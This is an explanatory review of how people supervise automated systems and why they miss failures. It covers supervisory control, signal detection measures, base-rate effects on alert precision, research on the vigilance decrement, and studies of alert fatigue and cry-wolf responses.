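# Supervisory control and alert fatigue: how people monitor automated systems and why they miss failures

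## What supervisors of automated systems do, and how their performance is measured

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in at intervals, while the system does the moment-to-moment work. Examples of supervisors include power-station operators, airline pilots for most of a flight, nurses with a row of bedside monitors, computer security analysts and, more recently, people who oversee AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little guidance). Automation tends to change these jobs more than it removes them. Bainbridge (1983) starts from the point that even a highly automated electricity network still needs people to supervise and adjust it.

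People who supervise automated systems sometimes miss failures that their own displays show. Researchers have studied why since the Second World War. One proposed remedy is trend supervision, in which a person watches rates, patterns and samples of a system's behaviour while automation handles single alerts. An alert is a signal from a system that calls for a person's attention; hospitals and industrial plants call it an alarm. If an alert meets a rule for escalation, the automation passes that case to a person for a decision. Whether trend supervision helps depends on what the supervisor's job consists of and how it is scored.

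### The supervisor's five tasks

The standard account of supervisory control comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines the term in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop by itself, reading sensors, acting on the world and using the new readings to correct its next action. The broad sense also includes computers that only condense data into a display, or that turn a brief command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. Supervisors may not know which kind is running, because they see and act only through the computer.

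The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. Like a manager, the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of every event in it. Sheridan and Hennessy add that even a person with access to all the relevant information might be unable to take it in. Someone therefore has to select what the supervisor sees.

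Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's behaviour as a cycle of five steps. A driver with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, goes through all of them:

1. Planning is deciding what to hand to the computer and when to take it back. The driver decides to use cruise control on the motorway and not in town.
2. Instructing is putting the plan into the computer, here by setting a speed and a following distance.
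3. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments while it runs.
4. Intervening is breaking into the automatic loop, whether to switch tasks, handle an emergency by hand or make a repair. The driver brakes.
5. Learning is taking from experience whatever will improve the next plan. The driver might conclude that the system is not to be relied on in heavy rain.

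These steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Supervisors alternate between watching and adjusting from moment to moment. After an intervention, they take longer to give new instructions, and longer still to apply what they learned to the next plan.

Sheridan's *Automation* lists six functions, adding diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a good argument for including it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that a relief valve stuck open and no instrument showed this to the operators, who faced hundreds of alarms and warnings within a very short period. The operators were monitoring the plant and did intervene, but they had settled on wrong explanations, and their interventions made the accident worse.

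### Four things a person can watch

Organisations give supervisors quite different things to look at, and the differences matter more than the job titles do.

| What the person watches | What the person does | What happens to a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Approves or rejects everything the system proposes | The person decides it |
| Each alert | Judges whatever a detector has flagged | The person decides it if the detector flagged it |
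| The trend | Follows rates, patterns and samples | Automation handles it unless it meets an escalation rule |
| Only the rules | Sets permissions and thresholds, and revises them from time to time | Automation handles it |

A supervisor who watches each action or each alert is doing alert-by-alert review, judging every case separately. A supervisor who watches trends might instead look at a control chart, which plots a rate over time with limits drawn around its ordinary variation.

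Public discussion mostly uses other terms, describing people as "in the loop" or "on the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces common definitions to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on the loop if an operator oversees the weapon and can override it, and out of the loop if the weapon acts without any human input. *Trusted Autonomy*, an engineering article, draws the same distinction between "in" and "on" for machines in general. A machine with a person in the loop stops and waits for commands, while one with a person on the loop can finish the task as the person monitors it.

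Approving each action is therefore work in the loop. Someone who watches only the rules is close to out of the loop, although the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list a further approach, "human-in-command", whose name would suit that person better. "On the loop" has to cover nearly everything else. It fits an analyst who examines every alert while the system carries on, and it fits a manager who looks at a chart once a week. (If the system holds each flagged action until the analyst decides, the analyst is in the loop for those cases and for no others.)

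The phrase "on the loop" also leaves out how much the person can do. It applies to operators of the Patriot air-defence missile system, which has two modes described by Cummings and colleagues. Under management by consent, an operator must approve each launch. Under management by exception, the system launches unless the operator vetoes it, and operators had about 15 seconds to do so. Crews typically left the system in the veto mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and Cummings and colleagues report a belief that problems in that mode were responsible.

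DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". One of his complaints is that which term applies depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving as a whole, but on it if the loop is only the regulation of speed and distance. Another is that the terms set no minimum for the quality of human involvement. Both complaints seem right, and saying what the person watches avoids at least the first problem.

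### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory provides a way to measure performance on any task in which an observer, human or machine, must tell real problems from harmless events. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, sets out the four possible outcomes. Reporting a real problem is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a harmless event is a false alarm, and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of real problems that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless events that the observer reports.

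Neither rate is a measure of skill. An observer who reports everything has a perfect hit rate. The theory's main use is to separate sensitivity, which is how well the observer tells problems from harmless events, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

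d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of event apart. The observer is reluctant to report when c is positive and inclined to report when c is negative.

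A detector that catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless events has a d′ of 2.92, since z(0.90) is 1.28, z(0.05) is −1.64, and 1.28 + 1.64 = 2.92. Its c is 0.18, a slight bias against flagging events. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection* describes an observer who would look equally good on hit rate alone, but whose false-alarm rate is 30% and whose d′ is only 1.81.

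The National Academies Press chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that an observer may miss a problem because they couldn't see it, or because they half saw it and wanted more evidence. Separating the two matters because a remedy for one doesn't work for the other. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still see faults as well as before but have become more reluctant to report them. Radiologists puzzled for years over why colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, until they learned that part of the disagreement came from differences in how much evidence each required. They were then instructed to read all images with a lenient criterion and afterwards re-read the positive ones with a strict one.

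The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from real problems and the evidence from harmless events follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal widths as especially doubtful, and researchers cannot test the assumption with yes-or-no data alone.

### Ten real problems in 10,000 events

Suppose that the detector above screens a system that handles 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are real problems. The base rate, the share of all events that are real problems, is 0.1%. The detector catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless events, which makes about 500 false alarms. The day's total is about 509 alerts, and their precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is 9 in 509, or about 1.8%. At two minutes an alert, a person needs 17 hours to review them, more than two full working days. (Reviewing every event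 at the same pace would take 333 hours.)

Nothing is wrong with the detector. The low precision comes from the base rate, and people find this hard to credit. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test that is right 99% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy are so numerous that their few errors swamp the true positives. Bayes' theorem gives the general form, in which B is the base rate:

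precision = (B × H) / [B × H + (1 − B) × F]

When the base rate B is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate F. Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which perhaps 20 belong to an intrusion. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of about 66%, and one that caught only 70% would have a precision of about 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to around 2%, even for a detector that catches every intrusion. Axelsson assumed these inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

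An obvious response is to make the detector stricter. Holding d′ fixed and moving only the criterion, the formulas give these results for the 10,000 events:

| False-alarm rate | Real problems caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% | 17 hours |
| 1% | 7.3 | 100 | 6.8% | 3.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 10 | 30% | 29 minutes |

The strictest setting gives the reviewer little work but misses more than half of the real problems. Only a better detector can reduce misses without raising false alarms. Catching 9 in 10 problems with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would require a d′ of about 4.4.

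Which row is best depends on the stakes. Gawron gives the optimum as a likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier the evidence must be under a real problem than under a harmless event before a report is worthwhile:

best ratio = [P(harmless) / P(problem)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

In the example, the first fraction is 999. If all outcomes mattered equally, the detector should flag an event only when the evidence favoured a real problem by at least 999 to 1, and it would then catch fewer than two of the ten real problems. Its actual setting, with a 5% false-alarm rate, corresponds to a ratio of about 1.7. That setting is sensible if the stakes in a real problem are about 590 times those in a harmless event, which is more plausible for a hospital than for a spam filter.

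The person who reviews the alerts also has a hit rate and a criterion, and the overall hit rate is the detector's hit rate multiplied by the reviewer's. If the detector flags nine of ten real problems and the reviewer recognises eight of those nine, the system as a whole catches eight of ten. The reviewer never sees the tenth problem because it is among the roughly 9,490 events that the detector passed as harmless.

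### Quiet displays, busy displays and reliable systems

A supervisor can fail to act on a real problem in different circumstances, so it helps to ask what they were doing at the time.

Some supervisors watch displays on which little happens. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students each supervise four simulated unmanned vehicles in four-hour sessions, and the students' tasks filled only 2.1% of the time. The typical failure in such work is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, the longer they keep watch. Norman Mackworth first measured it in the laboratory, after wartime radar observers had missed submarines.

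The reviewer with 509 alerts dismisses about 55 false alarms for every real problem. Alert fatigue means slower, fewer or less careful responses to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with such low precision would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to investigate each one. The probability calculation could not establish this, because it is a belief about how people behave.

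Complacency means checking a system that is usually right less than its real failure rate warrants. Not checking does not by itself prove complacency. Someone who never looks at the 9,490 unflagged events will be right about all but one of them, and whether that is complacent depends on how much harm that one event could do. The person may also not know the true failure rate. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

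## Why people miss rare events the longer they watch

Norman Mackworth began his experiments because radar observers were missing submarines, even though they had extensive training and every reason to do well. His results, published in 1948, showed that the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as people keep watching, sets in quickly.

Mackworth's clock test, described in Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), imitated a radar watch. A black pointer moved around a blank dial in steps of 0.3 inch, one step a second. Occasionally it moved 0.6 inch, and the person watching had to press a key. A session lasted two hours, or about 7,200 steps. Detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, and more slowly after that. The early loss was about 10%, according to the National Academies Press chapter. In later experiments the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes,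 with at least half of it in the first 15.

### What makes a watch harder

Later experimenters varied one feature of the watch at a time, and the National Academies Press chapter collects their results. The event rate, which is the number of events per minute that the observer has to inspect, harmless or not, seems to have the largest effect. When events come fast, people detect fewer signals (the events that matter), respond to them more slowly, and their performance declines more steeply. Adding harmless events also makes any one event less likely to be a signal. To separate the two effects, several experimenters raised the event rate while keeping the proportion of signals constant, and performance still got worse.

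Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of signals and detect the rest more slowly. People who begin with frequent signals also do better in later tests than people who begin with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test.

People are more likely to miss weak or brief signals, although making a signal last longer than about four seconds brings no further gain. In one experiment the sounds became abruptly louder halfway through the watch, and detections improved for the rest of it. People also do worse when signals come at irregular intervals or in unpredictable places, and they gradually come to watch the part of the display where signals have been most common. The timing of harmless events matters too, because observers can rest for a moment between events that come at regular intervals but not between irregular ones.

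Lack of sleep makes monitoring worse. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a person presses a key as soon as a timer starts running. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that lost sleep has moderate to large effects on this task, even in three-minute versions. A tired supervisor therefore starts the watch at a disadvantage. Klein and Feltmate also list sleep loss among the factors that speed up the decline during the watch.

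Most of these experiments used a single simple display, but a control room has many, and results from studies with several displays conflict. One experimenter asked people to watch three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal. Another group gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline over several hours. Their observers still missed many signals, so steady performance can mean that people were mediocre from the start.

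### Losing sensitivity or raising the criterion

People may detect fewer events over time because they become less sensitive to them or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. Psychologists began applying signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963, and their first results conflicted. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

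Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments, which Klein and Feltmate describe, suggested that both could be right. People listened to sounds for 45 minutes. Some heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in occasional bursts, so they could judge each sound on its own. Others heard tones and had to detect the occasional one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. Each task was given to one group at 15 sounds a minute and another at 30, and one sound in 15 was a signal at both rates. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four groups, as they do when the criterion becomes stricter. Sensitivity fell only in the group that judged loudness at the faster rate. Parasuraman concluded that a loss of sensitivity requires both a high event rate and a comparison against memory, and that even this combination does not guarantee it.

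A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues made the loss look much more general. They took 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and measured how far sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each watch, scaled by the error variation in the study. The average was 0.71. Five kinds of task had at least seven conditions each:

| What the observer compares | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Average fall in sensitivity |
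|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the same event | Low | Sounds, lights and the like | 7 | 0.91 |
| Parts of the same event | High | Sounds, lights and the like | 30 | 0.74 |
| Parts of the same event | High | Letters or numbers | 30 | 0.47 |
| An event with a remembered standard | Low | Sounds, lights and the like | 15 | 0.38 |
| An event with a remembered standard | High | Sounds, lights and the like | 45 | 0.72 |

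The first row has the largest average fall, though that average comes from seven conditions. On Parasuraman's account, only the last row should show much of a fall.

A serious problem with many of these measurements is that they can show a drop in sensitivity when only the observer's criterion has changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, trace this to the very low number of false alarms in vigilance experiments. For example, suppose an observer starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which gives a d′ of 3.93. The observer then becomes more reluctant to report a signal, with d′ unchanged, so the hit rate drops to 60% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. With a few hundred harmless events in each period, the researcher will probably count no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ cannot handle a rate of zero, so researchers substitute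 a small number such as 1%. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.17 to 2.58, even though the true d′ is still 3.93.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek showed in 2016 that sensitivity can seem to decline when there are too few false alarms to measure. People watched a stream of words and pressed a key for any four-legged creature. One group's stream also contained lures, creatures without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the researchers pooled all the responses. When they compared only the four-legged creatures with the lures, sensitivity no longer declined, but people still adopted a stricter criterion for responding. In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson, Besner, and Smilek (2016)*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree that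 Thomson's group passed over large parts of the literature, but they accept that a floor on false alarms can create a spurious loss of sensitivity.

### Lapses of attention

Neither side had allowed for lapses, in which a person stops doing the task for a few seconds. McCarley and Yamani found a way to measure lapses by varying the strength of the signals. Plotting the share of "yes" responses against signal strength gives an S-shaped curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain how to read it in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person will miss even an obvious signal. The bottom depends on how often an inattentive person guesses "yes".

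McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared how 99 young adults performed in the first and last parts of a visual monitoring task. In the last part, participants needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal, were worse at telling signals from other stimuli, and had more frequent lapses of attention.

The evidence for lower sensitivity has since weakened. When other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset, lapses accounted for what had looked like a sensitivity loss. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), criterion shifts and lapses again explained most of the decline. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity by having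 356 people judge the distance between two small marks in a noisy display, 40 times a minute. The participants' criterion became stricter and they lapsed more often, but the statistical evidence was decisively against any loss of sensitivity.

It seems likely that people on watch mostly stop reporting doubtful signals and sometimes stop paying attention, but can still recognise a signal about as well as before when they do attend. Klein and Feltmate caution against ruling out sensitivity loss for every kind of watch, and they want Parasuraman's classification repeated with methods that avoid the artefact. That is reasonable, since nobody has yet rerun most of the tasks in the 1995 meta-analysis with such methods.

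The decline may also be much smaller for people who watch numbers. Gyles and colleagues told participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds a screen showed four three-digit readings, and participants pressed a key if the readings as a group looked too high. Over 12 minutes the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and inattentive participants became less likely to guess "yes", but attentive participants got slightly better at estimating the average. These changes partly cancelled out, so the hit rate barely changed. However, 12 minutes is a short watch, and one screen in five was a signal, a higher rate than any real security officer would expect.

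### Rival explanations

The best-known explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue for it in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). On this view, a watch looks easy but drains the supply faster than it can refill, because the observer has to make one judgement after another without a pause. The theory fits the findings that people feel tired and stressed after a watch and that their performance declines more steeply on harder tasks. It predicts that only rest will restore performance. Trying harder could raise performance throughout the watch but should not stop the decline.

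Robison, Flores and Rudd tested that prediction in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026). Students watched characters that flashed up for 40 milliseconds and pressed a key for every zero. After each block of 90 characters, everyone had a 10-second pause, and half of the students saw their accuracy for the block during it. In the first experiment, with 595 students and nine minutes of watching, sensitivity fell by a standardised 0.60 in the group without feedback and hardly changed in the group with it. Part of the difference came from an improvement straight after the first feedback. From the second block onwards, sensitivity fell in both groups, by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In a second experiment, which had 99 students and lasted twice as long, it fell by 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. Both groups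 had the same amount of rest, so the result is hard to explain if only rest helps.

In a third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, feedback made no difference. Robison and colleagues then compared students by their scores on reasoning tests and found that feedback helped low scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. That might explain the lack of effect, but they had not planned the analysis, and the third experiment was also run in a different laboratory. I would be wary of any simple conclusion about feedback until someone repeats the work.

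Underload theories assume the opposite, that a watch is too dull to hold anyone's attention. They predict that people's minds will wander more as time passes, and that making the task more interesting will help. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe recent experiments that support both predictions. Greater interest and motivation slowed the growth of mind-wandering, and performance fell less. The main evidence against underload theories is that people find watches hard work. Gawron quotes Warm, Dember and Hancock as saying that "under load is a myth". Boredom also does not obviously explain why a faster stream of events makes performance worse. The reports of effort may be weaker evidence than they seem, since keeping one's mind on something dull can itself be tiring.

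Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in 2015, called resource-control theory. It holds that the supply of attention stays constant but the person's control over it weakens, so more of it goes to private thoughts. The theory predicts that other measures of control over attention should also decline during a watch, and *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) reports that they do. This finding does little to settle which theory is right, because exhausted resources could also weaken control. Both theories also imply that attentive observers should lose sensitivity, but McCarley, Gyles and colleagues did not find that loss.

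Another explanation is that observers' expectations change. Those who have practised with frequent signals begin a real watch expecting many, and become stricter about what they report as they learn how few there are. Gawron describes a possible feedback loop in which a strict observer misses weak signals, concludes that signals are even rarer, and becomes stricter still. Some of this adjustment is correct, since the best criterion depends on the base rate, but it becomes a problem when a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm. Changing expectations explain the shift in criterion well, but they do not explain lapses. Nor do they easily explain Mackworth's finding that a telephone call during the watch could restore performance, because the call gave the observer no information about how common signals were.

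McCarley, Gyles and colleagues think their results favour explanations based on expectation and mindlessness over those based on exhausted resources. Lupiáñez and colleagues doubt that any single theory can explain the decline. The mixture of criterion shifts and lapses suggests that it has at least two causes.

### Rare targets in visual search

Rarity causes misses even in people who have just started watching. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained a tool, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues traced it to people needing stronger evidence before they reported a target,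 although their ability to tell targets from other objects was unchanged.

A 1969 vigilance experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun supports the same conclusion. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. Klein and Feltmate report that hits and false alarms both rose with that share, and that sensitivity did not change during the watch.

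The effect also appears in experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

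This is a problem for alert-by-alert review. In the earlier example of 10,000 events a day, the detector raises the share of real problems from 0.1% of all events to 1.8% of alerts. A reviewer who sees only alerts is still looking for something about as rare as the tools in Wolfe's hardest condition.

### Watches outside the laboratory

Peter Hancock (*In search of vigilance*, 2013) argues that researchers partly create the vigilance decrement they study. He calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment. Experimenters impose a tedious task that the observer did not choose and cannot change, then treat the resulting decline as a fact about human attention. People at work, however, can often look elsewhere, talk to a colleague or reorganise the job.

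Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, acknowledge some support for this, citing work suggesting that experienced operators can compensate by drawing on their knowledge of procedures and of the current situation. They still believe the limits are real, relying heavily on a review by Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (2026), which they say found consistent deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Among lifeguards, experience reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

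Sharpe, Horne and Blacker add that the effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, were often above 0.70, and take this to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. That claim is too strong, because in studies that test the same people repeatedly, the measure normally leaves out stable differences between them. A small decline can therefore produce a high value if nearly everyone shows it. The three researchers also cite a finding that accidents are twice as severe in jobs that demand high vigilance, but such jobs may simply be more dangerous. The evidence that radiologists are slower and less accurate after a night shift concerns fatigue from a whole night's work, not half an hour at a screen.

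Laboratory watches can also be easier than real ones. The classic curves come from experiments with about 30 signals an hour, whereas sentries, according to See, may stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant. If people become stricter about what counts as a signal when signals are rare, sentries could miss a larger share than the experiments suggest, even if the experiments exaggerate the decline within a single watch. Hancock's objection is a good reason to distrust any universal figure for how long a person can keep watch. It does much less to explain the missed cancers, because those radiologists were doing their ordinary jobs.

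### Breaks, feedback and planted signals

Mackworth tested several remedies. According to Klein and Feltmate, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. But the students in Robison and colleagues' study had a 10-second pause about every minute and a half, and without feedback their performance still declined.

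Rotation, in which people alternate between monitoring and other work, extends the same idea, but the case for it is mostly inferred from the experiments on breaks. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker want trials that compare structured rotation with attempts to improve people's attention, and they say the field has no agreed, research-based limits on how long anyone should monitor continuously. Adding a second observer is another option, but it doesn't prevent every miss. Gawron cites mid-air collisions in which neither the pilot nor the air traffic controller noticed the danger.

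Feedback has a longer research record. Robison and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier experiments in which it improved vigilance and four publications in which it did not. The benefit can also last after feedback stops. Soldiers who received feedback while training to detect improvised bombs did better in a later test without it, although their performance still declined during the test. In practice, feedback is hard to provide because someone must know the right answer. A supervisor can quickly learn that an alarm was false, but may not learn of a missed problem for months, if ever.

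Planted test signals can address this problem. Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, a practice known as threat image projection, and then tell the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore get feedback on their misses and see threats more often than they would in real bags alone. The 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues lend some support to this approach. Several other attempts to correct people's criterion failed, but short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped them keep a good criterion through later periods with rare targets and no feedback. These laboratory experiments tested retraining in bursts, whereas airports insert test images during normal screening.

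Planted signals take up the reviewer's time. If 9 of 509 daily alerts are real, raising the share worth reporting to 10% would take 47 planted alerts, which would add about an hour and a half of work at two minutes each. Raising the share to 50%, as in the easy condition of Wolfe's experiment, would take 491 and nearly double the workload. Gawron compares false signals to crying wolf and warns that they can give operators a wrong idea of the system's state. Gawron also cites an experiment with a simulated radar display in which irrelevant signals greatly delayed responses to real ones. Someone has to make the planted signals, so they can only resemble problems that somebody has already thought of.

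## Why people stop responding to frequent alerts

Planted signals help on a quiet watch because real ones are rare. Intensive care nurses and security analysts, by contrast, may get hundreds of alerts in a shift, almost none of which need action, and they leave some unanswered. The term "alert fatigue" is used for at least three different causes of this. Sometimes alerts arrive faster than anyone could deal with them. Sometimes the person has time, but after many false alarms the signal no longer prompts a response, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Sometimes the person has correctly judged that answering isn't worth the effort.

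Nurses who miss alarms because they are overloaded need fewer alarms or more help. If they have learned to disregard an alarm, it needs to be more accurate, and they may need time to notice the improvement. If they ignore alarms for good reason, they will keep ignoring them until the alarms become more precise, easier to check or more important. Researchers can't distinguish these cases in most field data, because a device with many false alarms creates all three at once.

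### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect of false alarms in experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers were warned of an electric shock that never came, then warned again. They found the second threat less frightening. Later experiments let volunteers protect themselves, so Breznitz could study their behavior as well as their fear. In one design, the warnings came in three stages and people had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

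In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), James Bliss interrupted 138 students with alarms while they worked on another task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when 25% were true, for example. The other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. More urgent alarms and a harder main task also changed the response rate modestly.

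Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a person answers a random quarter of them, they will make the right choice for 62.5% of alarms on average. Ignoring every alarm would raise that to 75%. If misses are too harmful to ignore every alarm, answering all of them is the better policy, because matching leaves three quarters of the real problems unattended.

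The choice between answering all and answering none depends on the stakes. For a person who cannot check an alert, acting on it is worthwhile if

precision × cost of a miss > (1 − precision) × cost of acting needlessly

In the earlier example, 9 of 509 daily alerts were real. Responding to them all makes sense if a miss is at least 56 times as bad as a needless response. A missed cardiac arrest easily meets that threshold, but a missed reminder to update a form probably doesn't. We therefore need to know what the alerts were about before treating a high rate of ignored alerts as evidence that the person is at fault.

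### Alarms that people can check

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) comes closest to separating the causes. Across its four experiments, 256 students played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a quality-control station, where a red light marked the suspect ones. Students decided whether to send each container for rework while also doing mental arithmetic. The detector had the same hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (40%) for everyone. Only the base rate differed between groups, so the red light was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. After a practice round with feedback, the experimenters told the students exactly how often the alarm was right.

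In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, students whose alarms were correct 10% of the time answered about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct at most half the time, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. The scoring treated misses and false alarms alike, so the students who ignored every alarm when 10% or 30% were correct chose the best available policy.

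The second experiment let students open a menu to see the true state of the container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. Ignoring alarms became rare. Of the 32 students whose alarms were real 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second half of the experiment. The rest checked nearly every alarm, which was too often to maximize their score. Eight seconds of arithmetic earned about 1.1 points at the pace of the first experiment, while checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained an average of 0.4 points when one alarm in ten was real.

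Manzey and colleagues then tried to get the students to ignore alarms again. Nearly doubling the time each check took, to 14 seconds, made little difference. When a third task was added, students whose alarms were correct only 10% of the time began ignoring most of them, but those whose alarms were correct 30% of the time still mostly checked.

In all four experiments, only 10% of the alarms were real for the students in the low-precision group. These students didn't ignore the red light when checking was easy, but they did when they couldn't check or had too much else to do. If false alarms alone had taught them to ignore it, they should have ignored it even when checking was easy. This is good evidence that reasonable choice and overload can each produce what looks like a cry-wolf effect. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people learn to ignore alarms, because the students used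 the alarm for less than an hour and knew its exact odds. Nurses work with alarms for years without being told the odds.

### False alarms, misses and the 70% rule

Designers who balance false alarms against misses need to know which do more damage. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared their effects on 32 undergraduates, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials.

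| Alarm | Sensitivity to failures (d′) | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Misses most failures | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

People with the device that gave false alarms did worse than people with no alarm. They still reported 93% of the failures it signaled, so they were not ignoring it. Dixon and colleagues think they responded slowly because they were double-checking the gauge. A slow response can therefore be a sign of care, which complicates any study that uses response time to measure fatigue.

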